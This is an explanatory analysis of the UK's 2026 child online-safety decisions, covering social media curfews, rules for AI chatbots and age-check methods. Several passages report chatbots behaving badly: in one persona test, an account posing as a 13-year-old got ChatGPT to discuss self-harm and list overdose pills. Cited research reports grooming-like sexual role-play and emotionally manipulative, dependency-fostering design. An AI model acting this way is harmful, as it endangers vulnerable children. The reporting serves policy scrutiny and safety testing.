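The full response describes what will happen when teenagers "first start using social media". It does not explain whether companies must also change the settings of a 17-year-old who has had an account for years. If they don't have to, the defaults will not at first apply to many of the teenagers they are meant to help.

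### Why infinite scroll stays, and why under-16s have no separate rule

July's measures for social media deal only with autoplay and personalisation, and do not require a feed to end. In June the government had spoken of breaks in infinite scrolling for under-18s, according to ISPreview's *Gov Sets Out More Detail of UK Social Media Curfews and Restrictions* (2026). Kendall wrote in her foreword to the full response that the new defaults would "deal with infinite scroll", and Out-Law's *UK social media restrictions for under-18s confirmed* reported that they would prevent it.

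The government says these two changes will best help teenagers manage their time. Without autoplay, they must decide whether to watch the next video. They should also feel less pressure to keep going if posts aren't personalised, because the next one is less likely to be exactly what they want. This approach is reasonable because endless loading is also a convenient way to show search results or a friend's old photos. But the changes leave in place the feature that most respondents identified as persuasive, and ministers did not explain why they could not also require a stopping point, such as a button to load more posts.

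How easily users can stop scrolling depends largely on what replaces the personalised feed. A company could show only posts from accounts the user follows, in date order, which would soon run out of new material. It could instead show whatever is most popular in the country, which might be nearly as hard to leave. The full response does not say which of these would be acceptable.

Under-16s get no separate rule because the minimum age of 16 should keep them off the platforms altogether. The consultation paper had proposed limits on persuasive features for 13 to 15-year-olds, which the ban makes unnecessary on those platforms. On other services, the planned limits cover livestreaming and contact with strangers, so a 14-year-old may still use a game that sends notifications at 2am. A child who gets onto TikTok by claiming to be 18 will also miss the defaults and have the same endless, personalised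 feed as an adult.

### A limit that users can switch off

Critics soon objected that teenagers could turn the curfew off in their settings. Laura Trott, the Conservative education spokesperson, said that curfews teenagers "can simply switch off won't achieve anything", according to Net Influencer's *UK sets midnight curfew and default autoplay restrictions*. The Spectator's *In defence of midnight scrolling* (2026) asked why the government should bother if teenagers could undo the rule with a couple of clicks.

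The measures could have some effect, so "won't achieve anything" is too strong. Even in the less favourable Ofcom trials, defaults changed what a substantial minority of people did, and the Danish experiment showed that a very small obstacle can interrupt a habit. Many teenagers also want help cutting down. The Children's Commissioner, who welcomed the measures, said young people tell her they try and find it hard. A curfew that is on by default means they don't have to set one up.

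The critics are right, though, that the curfew is weakest for the people it is meant to help. A teenager who is halfway through a conversation at midnight has a strong reason to change the setting, and may need to do it only once. The Danish pause, by contrast, came back at nearly every visit. In the pilots, Savanta found that a clear outside rule changed behaviour more than awareness did, and a 13-year-old described pressing "ignore" whenever an existing time limit appeared. Parents had set up the pilot curfew and could enforce it, so its results cannot show how teenagers will respond to one they control themselves.

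Teenagers will probably keep some of the four defaults longer than others. They may leave notifications muted because they will not miss them while asleep. They are likely to turn the personalised feed back on first, since they will notice its absence whenever they open the app.

Companies will have a reason to encourage teenagers to switch off the protective defaults, because they earn more when people stay longer. Research by the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's digital rights charity, found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from such defaults and towards tools such as parental controls, according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*. That is a good argument for making the defaults compulsory, and a reason for the regulations to cover how companies may invite teenagers to switch them off. The curfew would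 be much stronger if it came back on the night after a teenager switched it off than if a teenager could cancel it permanently. Ministers have not said which they intend.

### A bedtime for people who can vote

Other critics thought the state had no business setting a bedtime at all. TechRadar's *How is it any of the government's business* took its headline from one such complaint. It seems odd not to trust sixteen-year-olds to decide when to put down their phones, since they can already vote in elections to the Scottish and Welsh parliaments and the government has promised them a vote in general elections.

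The curfew rule the government announced in July applies to companies, which will enforce it through account settings. Nobody will punish a 17-year-old for being on Instagram at 1am. Index on Censorship's *Governments should be protecting free expression not banning social media* (2026) asked in June how anyone could police a curfew for older teenagers, and imagined neighbours reporting them for using their phones in the street. The option to switch the curfew off largely answers this objection. Older teenagers also seem fairly comfortable with this kind of protection. In Ofcom's survey of 16 and 17-year-olds, 72% supported default safety settings and 64% supported fixed ones for under-18s, although the questions concerned location, contacts and messages, not night-time use.

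Access to political information is a more specific worry. Newswav's *Social media ban for under-16s a 'missed opportunity', critics say* reported concern in June about what the government's plans would mean for democratic engagement among 16 and 17-year-olds. Restricting use for six hours at night will make little difference to that. Switching off personalised feeds by default could matter more, because some teenagers in the pilots relied on TikTok for news. They might then see a wider range of views or just more celebrity gossip, depending on what each company shows instead.

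The two main objections would require opposite changes to the curfew. Making it compulsory would meet Trott's objection but would be much harder to justify for people old enough to vote, while dropping it would leave teenagers who want to stop at night to do so without help. The Mental Health Foundation's *Digital curfew is one step on the path to wider reform* called the optional version "a sensible step", which seems fair. It places little burden on older teenagers and may help some of them sleep, but the government has not shown that it will help many.

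## What was decided about children and AI chatbots?

In June 2026 the government decided to close mainly sexual AI chatbots to under-18s and to put the sexual features of general chatbots behind an age check. An AI chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, either as its own service, like ChatGPT, or inside another one. In July the government announced that AI chatbots will have to impose regular breaks on everyone under 18, and it promised to act on harmful mental health advice. Sixteen and 17-year-olds will not be able to switch off the breaks, although they will be able to switch off the overnight curfew on social media. The government set no minimum age for general chatbots, so the law will not stop a ten-year-old from using one for homework.

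### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act has no category for chatbots, so a provider's duties depend on what its service can do, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share content with each other on it or on the service it belongs to, or if it searches several websites or databases. Providers of other chatbots must still check users' ages if the chatbot can produce pornography.

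| Kind of chatbot | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a service where users share content | My AI, inside Snapchat | Duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children |
| Searches the live web | ChatGPT | Duties on illegal content and on content harmful to children |
| Can produce pornography, without sharing or search | A companion app that makes explicit pictures | Highly effective age assurance to keep children away from the pornography |
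| None of these | An app where the user talks to one invented character, which answers only from its own model | Nothing |

ChatGPT is in the second row because Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* describes it as an AI search chatbot. The two companion apps are hypothetical, since Ofcom's explainer does not classify particular products.

Ofcom describes the rule on pornography as applying to images, video and audio, and does not mention text. An app that only writes sexual role-play therefore seems not to need the age check, and if it also has no search or sharing features, the Act does not stop a 13-year-old from using it.

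These distinctions have little to do with what a child experiences. A company could bring a homework helper under the Act by adding web search and take it out by removing the search, while the conversations stayed much the same. The gap is smaller than it may appear from the table, because the UK government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots children use most. But Ofcom notes that the Act does not cover some of the content chatbots produce, so a company's duties under the Act may not apply to every answer its chatbot gives.

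### What became of the February promise

In February, weeks after the Grok affair, Starmer promised that every chatbot provider would have to follow the rules on illegal content. Parliament has since given ministers the power to impose that duty, through section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act became law on 29 April and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act.

Section 216A lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit priority offences. Ministers could give chatbot companies the same duties on illegal content as social networks and search engines have. They could also require companies to report child sexual abuse material, let Ofcom fine them, and exempt some kinds of service altogether.

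The power came into force immediately, but it creates no duties until ministers use it. In June, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) noted that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating chatbots. Ministers had explained the delay in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) from the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and DSIT. They argued that chatbots work differently from social networks, and that ministers needed to consult and gather evidence on which duties would be effective before writing the details.

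The government had not used the power by July, when it said it would "act swiftly" to close the loophole. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires it to report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has put forward draft regulations by then. A report alone would meet this requirement, so the Act sets no deadline for introducing the duty itself.

On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. This was tougher than the ministers' preferred option of extending the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke lists new offences in the finished Act for tools that generate child abuse images or fake nudes, but none for chatbots in general.

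Others thought ministers were taking too much power for themselves. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. The *Delegated powers memorandum* refers to the "Henry VIII nature of the power", the usual British term for a power that lets ministers change an Act without a new one. It defends the power on the grounds that both Houses must approve the regulations and that ministers may use it only against illegal content and priority offences.

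Even if the rules on illegal content were extended to a chatbot that answers only from its own model, it might still give a 13-year-old advice that encourages an eating disorder, because such advice is often legal. To prevent that, ministers would probably need section 214A, a power that the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* created to protect children from harm. The social media ban is based on this power, and the decisions of June and July seem to be too.

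### What the consultation asked

The UK government's consultation paper included five questions about chatbots. Three invited written answers on the benefits to children, which functions should have a minimum age, and how age restrictions would affect families, privacy and business. Another asked which of twelve features were the riskiest for children. The features included realism, flattery, memory of earlier conversations, false answers, sexual role-play, and the imitation of friendship, romance or empathy. The last question asked whether chatbots should have a minimum age, limits on certain features, both or neither.

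None of these questions mentioned compulsory breaks or mental health advice, the subjects of the July decisions. The paper said only that time limits might suit some chatbots, so nobody knows how much support there is for breaks. The nearest figure in the UK government's full response is that 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, but this concerns how companies design chatbots.

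According to the UK government's progress statement, 95% of respondents to the parents' survey wanted restrictions on what chatbots can do, as did 74% of people aged 16 to 21 in the children's survey. These figures come from the open surveys, which had overstated parents' support for a minimum age of 16 on social media. The 74% also includes many adults, whom the restrictions would not affect, although the progress statement elsewhere presents it as the view of "children".

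The government only partly followed these answers. More than 90% of parents also supported a minimum age for chatbots, as did 66% of the young people. Ministers had cited similar support from parents to justify the social media ban, but they decided against a minimum age for general chatbots. They probably thought children would lose too much without them, since the same chapter of the progress statement calls using AI safely an increasingly important skill.

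### How children use chatbots

Recent surveys consistently show that most older children have tried a chatbot. Estimates of how many use one for company vary, largely because the surveys use different definitions of this.

| Survey | Ages | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, 2025–26 | 8 to 15 | 53% had used AI of some kind |
| Internet Matters | 9 to 17 | 64% used AI chatbots |
| Ofcom, November 2026 | 11 to 17 | 81% had used a chatbot in the past six months |
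| McStay and Bakir, 2025 | 13 to 18 | 79% had used an "AI companion", usually ChatGPT |

Ofcom's figures of 53% and 81% cannot be compared to measure growth, because the second leaves out the youngest children and covers only chatbots. By comparison, about two-thirds of adults use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that more than a third of the children who use chatbots do so every day, and over half use them for homework or hobbies.

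A minority of children who use chatbots do so for company. The UK government quotes Internet Matters' finding that 12% of children who use chatbots talk to them because they have no one else to talk to, which is about 8% of all children aged 9 to 17. In Ofcom's November research, 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) found that vulnerable children were more likely than other children to use chatbots, and more likely to use them for companionship.

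*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) describes the survey that produced the much higher figure of 79%. Andrew McStay, who studies technology and society at Bangor University, and Vian Bakir counted teenagers who used a mainstream chatbot as a companion, not only those who used a specialised app. Of the 1,009 teenage users in the survey, 78% used ChatGPT. The most common reason users gave was to get advice, and only about 5% cited romance or sex. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

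### The evidence of harm

The Online Safety Act Network set up a ChatGPT-5 account posing as a 13-year-old. Within two minutes the chatbot was discussing self-harm and eating disorders, and within 40 minutes it had listed pills for an overdose, according to a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. The test shows that a large company's safeguards could fail quickly, but it used one persona on a 2025 model, so it doesn't show how today's chatbots behave or how often a real child would get such answers.

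The peer who described the test used it to argue that the Online Safety Act did not cover chatbots like this. That claim is doubtful, because ChatGPT can search the web and Ofcom classes it as a search chatbot. The test may be better evidence of how well OpenAI was complying, or of which answers the duties apply to, than of the loophole ministers promised to close.

The UK government relied on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Internet Watch Foundation and Common Sense Media for its evidence on sexual content. It said they had found behaviour resembling grooming on both "romantic companion" apps and general chatbots. As evidence of emotionally manipulative design, it also cited a report by Parents Together Action and the Heat Initiative about children's accounts on Character.AI, a companion service. The government did not say in its progress statement how the organisations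 ran their tests or how often the chatbots behaved this way. Tests that look for failures can show what a chatbot is capable of, but they are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

Children's own accounts help fill that gap. A 13-year-old girl told Childline, the NSPCC's helpline, that characters in an AI app sometimes became "quite sexual". She had seen more explicit things online, but "roleplaying about it feels more real, I guess". The NSPCC alters such accounts to protect children's identities, and they may not be exact quotations. Still, hers suggests that a conversation might affect a child differently from a video because the child takes part in it.

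There is less evidence on emotional dependence. The UK government cited research on American users that suggested long sessions and humanlike design can lead children to treat chatbots as friends or partners. The research does not show how often this happens in Britain or whether it harms children. Orben's team found that good evidence on cause and effect is lacking for chatbots, as it is for social media. The UK government also called the evidence on children's development and critical thinking inconclusive.

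In McStay's survey, two-thirds of teenage users said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with it. That would be a large number of teenagers nationally, and those most attached to a chatbot may be the least likely to notice the effect. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether chatbots made these teenagers withdraw or they were lonely to begin with. Many users also misunderstood the technology, with 56% believing AI companions could genuinely think and nearly a quarter believing they could feel.

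Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions and online safety, on 24 November 2026, four months after ministers made their decisions, but it can still inform the regulations.

### The evidence of benefit

The UK government said parents and young people ranked finding information and getting support for learning as the two main benefits of chatbots. A 15-year-old in the Scottish Highlands described asking AI to explain a maths question when the teacher's explanation had not worked. Amelia, a 15-year-old with dyslexia, told the National Youth Agency that without a chatbot she would struggle and "probably, like knock myself down a bit". The agency thought chatbots could help children with special educational needs and disabilities to reach their full potential.

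The consultation paper cites polling by Nominet in which 58% of people aged 8 to 17 thought AI made their lives better and 12% disagreed. Like the evidence of harm, most of this evidence is self-reported. It does not show that children who use chatbots learn more, and a pupil who gets an essay from one may learn less. But Amelia's account is a good reason to be careful with a blanket age limit, because the children who would gain most from a patient explanation may have few other places to get one.

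Some children also value chatbots as a way to talk about their feelings without being judged. This makes the policy harder to decide, because the conversations that worry ministers may comfort a child who has no one else to talk to.

### Sexual chatbots and sexual features

Under the June decision on sexual content, chatbots whose "primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships to their users" will be closed to under-18s. General chatbots will stay open to children, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction. The UK government later said Britain would be the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s.

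The first part closes the gap for apps that write sexual role-play without producing pictures. Another advantage is that it matches the familiar rule that under-18s may not use pornography sites. But the phrase "primary purpose" is hard to apply. McStay notes that the companion app Replika advertises itself as "the AI friend to fall in love with". If most of its users want a friend and some want a sexual partner, its primary purpose is a matter of opinion, and the company has a clear incentive to emphasise friendship.

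The second part is even vaguer, because the government described it in three ways on the same day. The progress statement referred to features that "enable" sexually explicit interaction, while Kendall's foreword to it referred to features "specifically designed" to enable it. In its press release, the government promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities", which could include romance without sex.

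The wording could decide whether the rule affects the most popular chatbots. If a company offers no adult mode but a determined 14-year-old can talk its chatbot into sexual role-play, the company might have no feature to put behind an age check under Kendall's wording, because it never designed one for that purpose. Under the broader wording, it would have to prevent the role-play or check the user's age. According to McStay, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism raised this problem and warned that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might fall outside the rule. The broader wording fits better with the government's stated aim and with its evidence that general chatbots have engaged children in sexual role-play.

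The UK government says children should not be having "sexual discussions" with chatbots. Taken literally, that could include a 15-year-old asking about contraception, a question chatbots surely should answer. The regulations will have to distinguish sexual role-play from sex education, and ministers have not yet said how they will do this.

McStay mainly objects that both parts fail to address what most teenagers use chatbots for. If about 5% of teenage users go to a chatbot for romance or sex and far more go for advice, an age limit on sexual content won't affect most of their use. This is a good argument for doing more but a weaker one against the age limit, since a small share of a very large group is still many children, and the harm to them may be serious.

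### Compulsory breaks

Ministers chose breaks to address excessive use and emotional attachment. They have not decided how often the breaks will happen or how long they will last, and will ask experts, including their academic panel. The government does not say whether a chatbot must stop answering during a break or may simply suggest one, although calling the breaks "mandatory" implies that it must stop.

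It is also unclear how companies will know who should get a break. The government has promised not to require an age check to use general chatbots, but a company cannot give breaks only to under-18s unless it can tell which users are under 18. It could interrupt everyone, estimate age from the account, or rely on the age a user typed in, though a child who claimed to be 25 would then avoid the breaks.

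Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt, and the regulations will define the rest. The full response mentions no exemption for education, although the government is developing AI tutors for schools. Without an exemption, a break could interrupt a lesson or cut off a pupil with dyslexia in the middle of an essay.

There is little evidence on whether breaks would work. The six-second pause in the Danish experiment reduced teenagers' social media use by interrupting the habit of opening an app, whereas these breaks would interrupt a conversation already under way. A break may help a teenager who has lost track of time, but a lonely child can wait ten minutes and return to the same affectionate character, or use another chatbot in the meantime.

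Many respondents worried more about the kind of conversation children have with chatbots than about how long it lasts. In the full survey, 80% saw particular risks where chatbots imitate friendship, as did 68% of people aged 16 to 21 in the children's survey. The UK government agreed that friendships with humanlike chatbots could harm children's social and emotional development, but it did not restrict them. It said a humanlike chatbot can be useful under supervision, for instance to practise a foreign language.

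The government has been much stricter about AI in schools. Its safety standards for AI products in education, summarised in the consultation paper, ban manipulative design, language that simulates emotion, and even the use of the first person. A pupil could therefore use an impersonal AI tutor at school and a chatbot at home that says it has missed her. Extending the school standards to general chatbots would be difficult, because companies would have to either change the product for adults as well or find out which users are children. But ministers could have adopted some of the standards, such as the ban on language that encourages secrecy or isolation.

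McStay proposes another way to limit simulated friendship. A standard published in June 2026 by the engineering body IEEE recommends that companies tell users that a chatbot has no feelings, repeat this during long sessions, look for early signs of dependence and direct distressed users to human help. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it, and it has little force unless regulators adopt it. Its advantage over a break is that it addresses the mistaken belief that the chatbot cares. New York already requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion.

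### Harmful mental health advice

Fourth, the UK government promised to work out a policy on chatbots that give children harmful, inaccurate or unverified mental health advice. It says it will take "stronger action" and consider every option, including a ban on children's use of certain services if other rules prove insufficient. It has not said what would make advice "unverified", which services might face a ban, or when it will decide.

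Medical regulation may provide part of the answer. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, can act against chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. That could include a "therapy" app that makes medical claims, but probably not a general chatbot that makes none, even if it responds to a teenager in distress. The MHRA is reviewing its approach to AI in healthcare, and the government plans a mental health strategy that will deal with chatbots.

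The Mental Health Foundation told the consultation that unlicensed chatbots, unlike therapy, are commercial products whose designers may want to foster dependency. The National Youth Agency was more concerned about children for whom a chatbot is the main or only source of support. These concerns need somewhat different remedies. Stricter standards would deal with bad advice, but a child with nobody else to talk to also needs a person. That child could end up with less help if the government closed the service. A duty to put children in touch with human support would help them more than a ban, provided someone was available to answer.

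### A duty to assess the risks

The UK government records that some organisations wanted "risk-based duties on AI chatbots", a broader approach than a list of forbidden features, and says it will return to the idea. A company would have to assess how its chatbot might harm children and reduce those risks, much as services under the Online Safety Act already do for harmful content. The assessment could cover flattery, simulated friendship and bad advice without a legal definition of each, and the company would have to repeat it when the product changed.

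The drawback is that the company would make the first judgement about its own product, which was the Children's Commissioner's complaint about the existing law. A fixed rule, such as an age limit of 18 for sexual role-play, is easier for Ofcom to enforce and for parents to understand. Chatbots probably need both approaches, because fixed rules will always be slow to catch up with new features. Ministers have so far chosen the fixed rules. A company whose companion app answers only from its own model, and is friendly rather than sexual, will have to give children breaks and may later have to deal with illegal content. It will still have no general duty to consider how a friendship with the app affects children.

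## Can age checks and action on VPNs make the rules hold?

A minimum age of 16 works only if companies can tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which is harder than telling a child from an adult. In October 2026 Ofcom named four kinds of age check that it thinks can do this. All four depend on photo identification to some extent, and Ofcom expects some children to get past them. Children can also use VPNs to avoid the checks, because a platform may not ask for a British age check if the user appears to be in another country. Ministers considered an age limit for VPNs and rejected it in July.

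### Documents, faces and account data

Companies can establish a user's age from records, appearance or behaviour. Records give the most certain result. The user shows a passport or driving licence and takes a live photo, which software compares with the one in the document. A bank can also confirm the age it has on file, and a digital identity service can check someone's documents once and then confirm their age to other companies.

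Software can instead estimate a person's age from observable characteristics such as facial features or voice, according to the Australian Government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial*. POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology, distinguishes age estimation from facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with other images. Estimation needs no name or document, but it gives only a likely age.

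A platform can also infer age from account data, such as how long the account has existed, whom the user follows and what they watch. Users don't have to do anything, so a company can check every account this way. But the method relies on account activity, so it can identify a 14-year-old only after the child has used the service for a while. Ofcom does not accept inference as a check at sign-up, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), an article on the VPN review site VPNLab.

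### Why 16 is harder to check than 18

Ofcom had already listed seven methods that can show whether someone is 18. According to VPNLab, only four of them work for 16- and 17-year-olds.

| Method | What it shows | Works at 16 and 17? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID matching | The date of birth on a document that matches the user's face | Yes |
| Digital identity service | An age that the service has already verified | Yes |
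| Banking check | The age in the bank's records | Yes |
| Facial age estimation | A likely age | Yes, with a second check for anyone near the limit |
| Credit card | That the holder is at least 18 | No |
| Mobile network check | That the customer is at least 18 | No |
| Email-based check | That the user of the address is at least 18 | No |

The last three fail because they can't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 12-year-old. Neither can have a credit card, for example. Adults may still use these methods to get onto social media.

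Facial age estimation is inexact, so services set a "challenge age" above the legal limit and ask anyone who appears younger than that for better proof. POST gives the example of services that must keep out under-18s, which commonly set a challenge age of 25. The people who are old enough but still have to give more proof are then mostly aged 18 to 24, and many of them have a driving licence or a credit card. With a limit of 16, they would include nearly everyone aged 16 and 17, who have fewer ways to prove their age.

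### How many would pass and how many would be refused

Some published error rates are very high. Orrick cites an analysis of trial data in which existing age estimation software wrongly passed between 25% and 73% of under-16s, depending on the age group. The highest rate presumably belongs to 15-year-olds, who are closest to the limit. A rate above 50% suggests that the software tended to overestimate that group's age.

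Those rates cover only the children who should have failed. A simple calculation can also cover 17-year-olds. Suppose the software is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, so that about two-thirds of its estimates fall within two years of the true age. This assumption is based on Ofcom's statement that estimates can be a few years out, and real products may do better or worse. A child aged fifteen and a half would then pass a cut-off of 16 40% of the time, because the estimate would be at least half a year too high that often.

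| Cut-off | Passed, of 100 people aged 15½ | Refused, of 100 people aged 17½ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 23 |
| 18 | 11 | 60 |
| 20 | 1 | 89 |

No cut-off in the table works well for both 15-year-olds and 17-year-olds. A service that set its cut-off at the age limit of 16 would admit a large share of 15-year-olds and turn away nearly a quarter of 17-year-olds. A cut-off of 20 would keep out almost all 15-year-olds, but most 17-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way, as would 23% of people aged twenty-one and a half.

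Face scans are therefore most useful to adults in their thirties and older, who won't need to find a document. They will be much less useful to 16- and 17-year-olds, who are legally allowed to join.

### What Ofcom concluded in October

In June, Kendall asked Ofcom for a rapid assessment of what highly effective age assurance looks like at 16. In her letter, published by DSIT, she also asked which new methods were emerging and said that enforcing the ban must be a top priority for the regulator. Ofcom sent a first response within days. According to CMS's summary, Ofcom said that checks at 16 were technically feasible, but that there were fewer methods than at 18 and their accuracy near the age limit needed more work.

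Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed on 29 October. It judged each method by the four tests that Ofcom already applies at 18. Ofcom found photo ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation "currently capable of being highly effective", as quoted in Jackson's *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (2026). Typing in a date of birth, agreeing to terms that set an age limit, and getting a parent's consent did not meet the standard.

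The words "capable of being" matter for facial age estimation. Because a face scan can be wrong by a few years, it can meet the standard only as part of a system that sends doubtful cases to a second check. That check is usually an identity document, which Ofcom called a "backstop".

Ofcom will not tell platforms which of the four to use. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found that the rules did not work. Platforms must choose methods that work for their own users and protect those users' data. A company with mostly adult users can rely on face scans, while one with many teenagers can put more effort into documents and bank records. Companies can also choose the method that turns away the fewest customers, so how well the rules hold depends heavily on whether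 Ofcom checks the results.

Stanciuc reports that the government will decide by the end of 2026 which checks to require, and that the ban is due to start on ten of the biggest platforms in March 2027. Ofcom will consult on draft guidance only once ministers have put the regulations before Parliament. If they do so in late December, companies will have about three months to read the rules, comment on the guidance and build their systems. Oliver Griffiths of Ofcom had asked for regulations as clear and specific as possible, including about which services they cover. He explained in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* (2026) that clear law had made it easier for companies to comply and for Ofcom to enforce in the first year of the Online Safety Act.

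### Teenagers who have no photo ID

Ofcom estimates that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026) quotes a Guardian article reporting that these teenagers could at first be locked out of social media. Ofcom thinks people without photo ID will probably have to get some.

Stanciuc writes that 94% of 16 and 17-year-olds have photo ID, while VPNLab applies the 94% to everyone aged 16 and over. VPNLab's version is more likely to be right, because the UK has roughly 1.6 million people aged 16 and 17, and the 150,000 without photo ID would be about 9% of them, not 6%.

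The 150,000 are people who lack two particular documents, so the number who will fail every check is probably lower. Some of these teenagers will have a bank account, as about 90% of their age group do, and in Scotland a Young Scot card can serve as digital identification. A few will look old enough to pass a face scan. But these teenagers may well lack other kinds of proof too. Someone who has never been abroad, isn't learning to drive and has no bank account is more likely to come from a poor family or to have been in care, and a passport costs money. The government has promised that the ban will not unfairly disadvantage any group, and a free form of proof would be an obvious way to keep that promise.

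### Which adults will have to prove their age

To identify users under 16, a platform must also establish that everyone else is older. In June the UK government reassured adults in its *Fact sheet new rules to protect children online* that many of them would not need a check, because their account had been open for more than 16 years, was linked to a credit card, or used an email address that had passed an age check elsewhere. Others would already have proved their age under the Online Safety Act. For the rest, the process could be as simple as a "facial recognition check", by which the government presumably meant facial age estimation.

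In October Ofcom, by contrast, said that "many" adults would have to verify their age. The two statements can both be true because the UK has tens of millions of social media users, but Ofcom's gives a better idea of what to expect, because the exemption for old accounts is narrower than it sounds. Instagram opened in October 2010, Snapchat a year later and TikTok later still. In March 2027 only people who joined Instagram in its first few months will have had an account there for 16 years, and nobody will have had a Snapchat or TikTok account for that long. The exemption will mainly help long-standing users of Facebook, YouTube and X.

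Ofcom's approach is more flexible than a fixed period of 16 years. Some existing users may avoid a check if the service already holds accurate and reliable information that they are over the age limit, and platforms may infer some adults' ages from their past activity. This is a sensible use of inference, which is poor at telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds but can easily identify someone who has posted about their grandchildren for eight years as an adult. New users and adults who rarely post are the most likely to face a check.

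### The privacy objections

The main worry about age checks is what happens to the evidence people submit. Jackson writes that many adults are uncomfortable giving biometric or financial data to age verification companies they have never heard of to use an ordinary service. He points to Discord, where a security breach exposed UK users' identity documents. People can't change their face or date of birth after a leak as easily as they can a password.

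Others object in principle. In *The UK’s New Under-16 Social Media Ban Will Cause More Harm*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, Collings and York (2026) accuse British politicians of planning to "eviscerate privacy and free speech". That is strong language for a rule that leaves adults free to post whatever the law allows. The objection has more force for people who depend on anonymity, such as an employee exposing wrongdoing or a woman hiding from a violent former partner. They may stay away from a platform that requires a passport, even if the company promises to delete the image.

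James Baker (2026) of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, objects that Ofcom's list leaves out age signals from devices, in which Apple, Google or Microsoft tells an app the user's age range. With such signals, someone who has already proved their age to one of these companies would not have to give more data to every platform.

A signal of this kind would reduce the number of companies that handle documents, but it is only as reliable as the check behind it. According to VPNLab, Ofcom reported on the day it published its assessment that app stores mostly rely on the age a user types in, so the signal could pass on a false date of birth. The idea may return. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, wants protections "built into" smartphones and switched on by default, and Ofcom raised the question of what operating systems and app stores should do in its July *Report on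 the use of age assurance*.

The government responds to the privacy objections by saying that people will have a range of methods to choose from and that many adults will need no new check. Ofcom says companies can use each of the four methods in ways that protect privacy and comply with data protection law. It worked on that part of the assessment with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

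These replies are fair as far as the technology goes. A bank or digital identity service can confirm that someone is over 16 without telling the platform their name, and a company can delete a face scan as soon as it has an estimate. But the fact that these protections are possible doesn't mean companies must use them, and users will find it hard to tell a careful company from a careless one. Privacy can also conflict with accuracy. A face scan reveals less about a person than a passport does, but it is least reliable for people close to 16, so the youngest lawful users are the most likely to have to show a document.

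### What age checks have achieved so far

Britain has had compulsory age checks for the most harmful kinds of content since July 2025. Miah and Littlewood (2026), in *Online Safety*, report that 32 pornography, dating and social media services carried out 69 million checks in the second half of that year. Companies can therefore run checks on a very large scale, but the total doesn't measure how many children the checks stopped, since one adult may account for several. Miah and Littlewood also note a rise in VPN use.

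Ofcom concluded in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that highly effective age checks work "when implemented properly", but warned that more needed to be done before the ban starts. Wiggin calls the results mixed. A ban at 16 will need the same systems to make a finer distinction for far more people.

In Australia, many children kept their accounts after the ban began. In June, Ofcom said the Australian evidence did not yet show that the age-inference models many platforms use could support an effective ban at 16 while protecting privacy. By early July, teenagers were outsmarting the ban and fines had doubled, according to a Slashdot headline.

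The British government presents its standard, highly effective age assurance, as tougher than the "reasonable steps" that Australian law requires. If British platforms check users when they sign up, rather than relying on inference to find children later, they should miss fewer of them. But more adults will have to prove their age than in Australia, where the approach seems to have spared most adults a check but left many children on the platforms.

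### How children get past age checks

In Internet Matters research cited in the UK government's full response, 32% of children admitted bypassing an age check. The two most common methods were entering a false date of birth, which 13% of those aged 9 to 16 had done, and borrowing someone else's account, which 9% had done. Ministers concluded that VPNs were only part of the problem. In the open parents' survey, 59% of respondents thought children would try to get round age restrictions on social media.

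The 32% figure describes children's behaviour under the old rules, and the ban should change that behaviour. A false date of birth works only where a company takes the user's word for it, which Ofcom no longer accepts at 16. Proper checks should remove this method, the most popular one, almost completely. They will do less about borrowed accounts, because an older brother can pass a check honestly and then hand over his phone. To catch this, a platform has to keep watching for signs that the person using the account is a child. Ofcom recommends inference for this purpose, along with easier ways to report accounts that seem to belong to someone under age.

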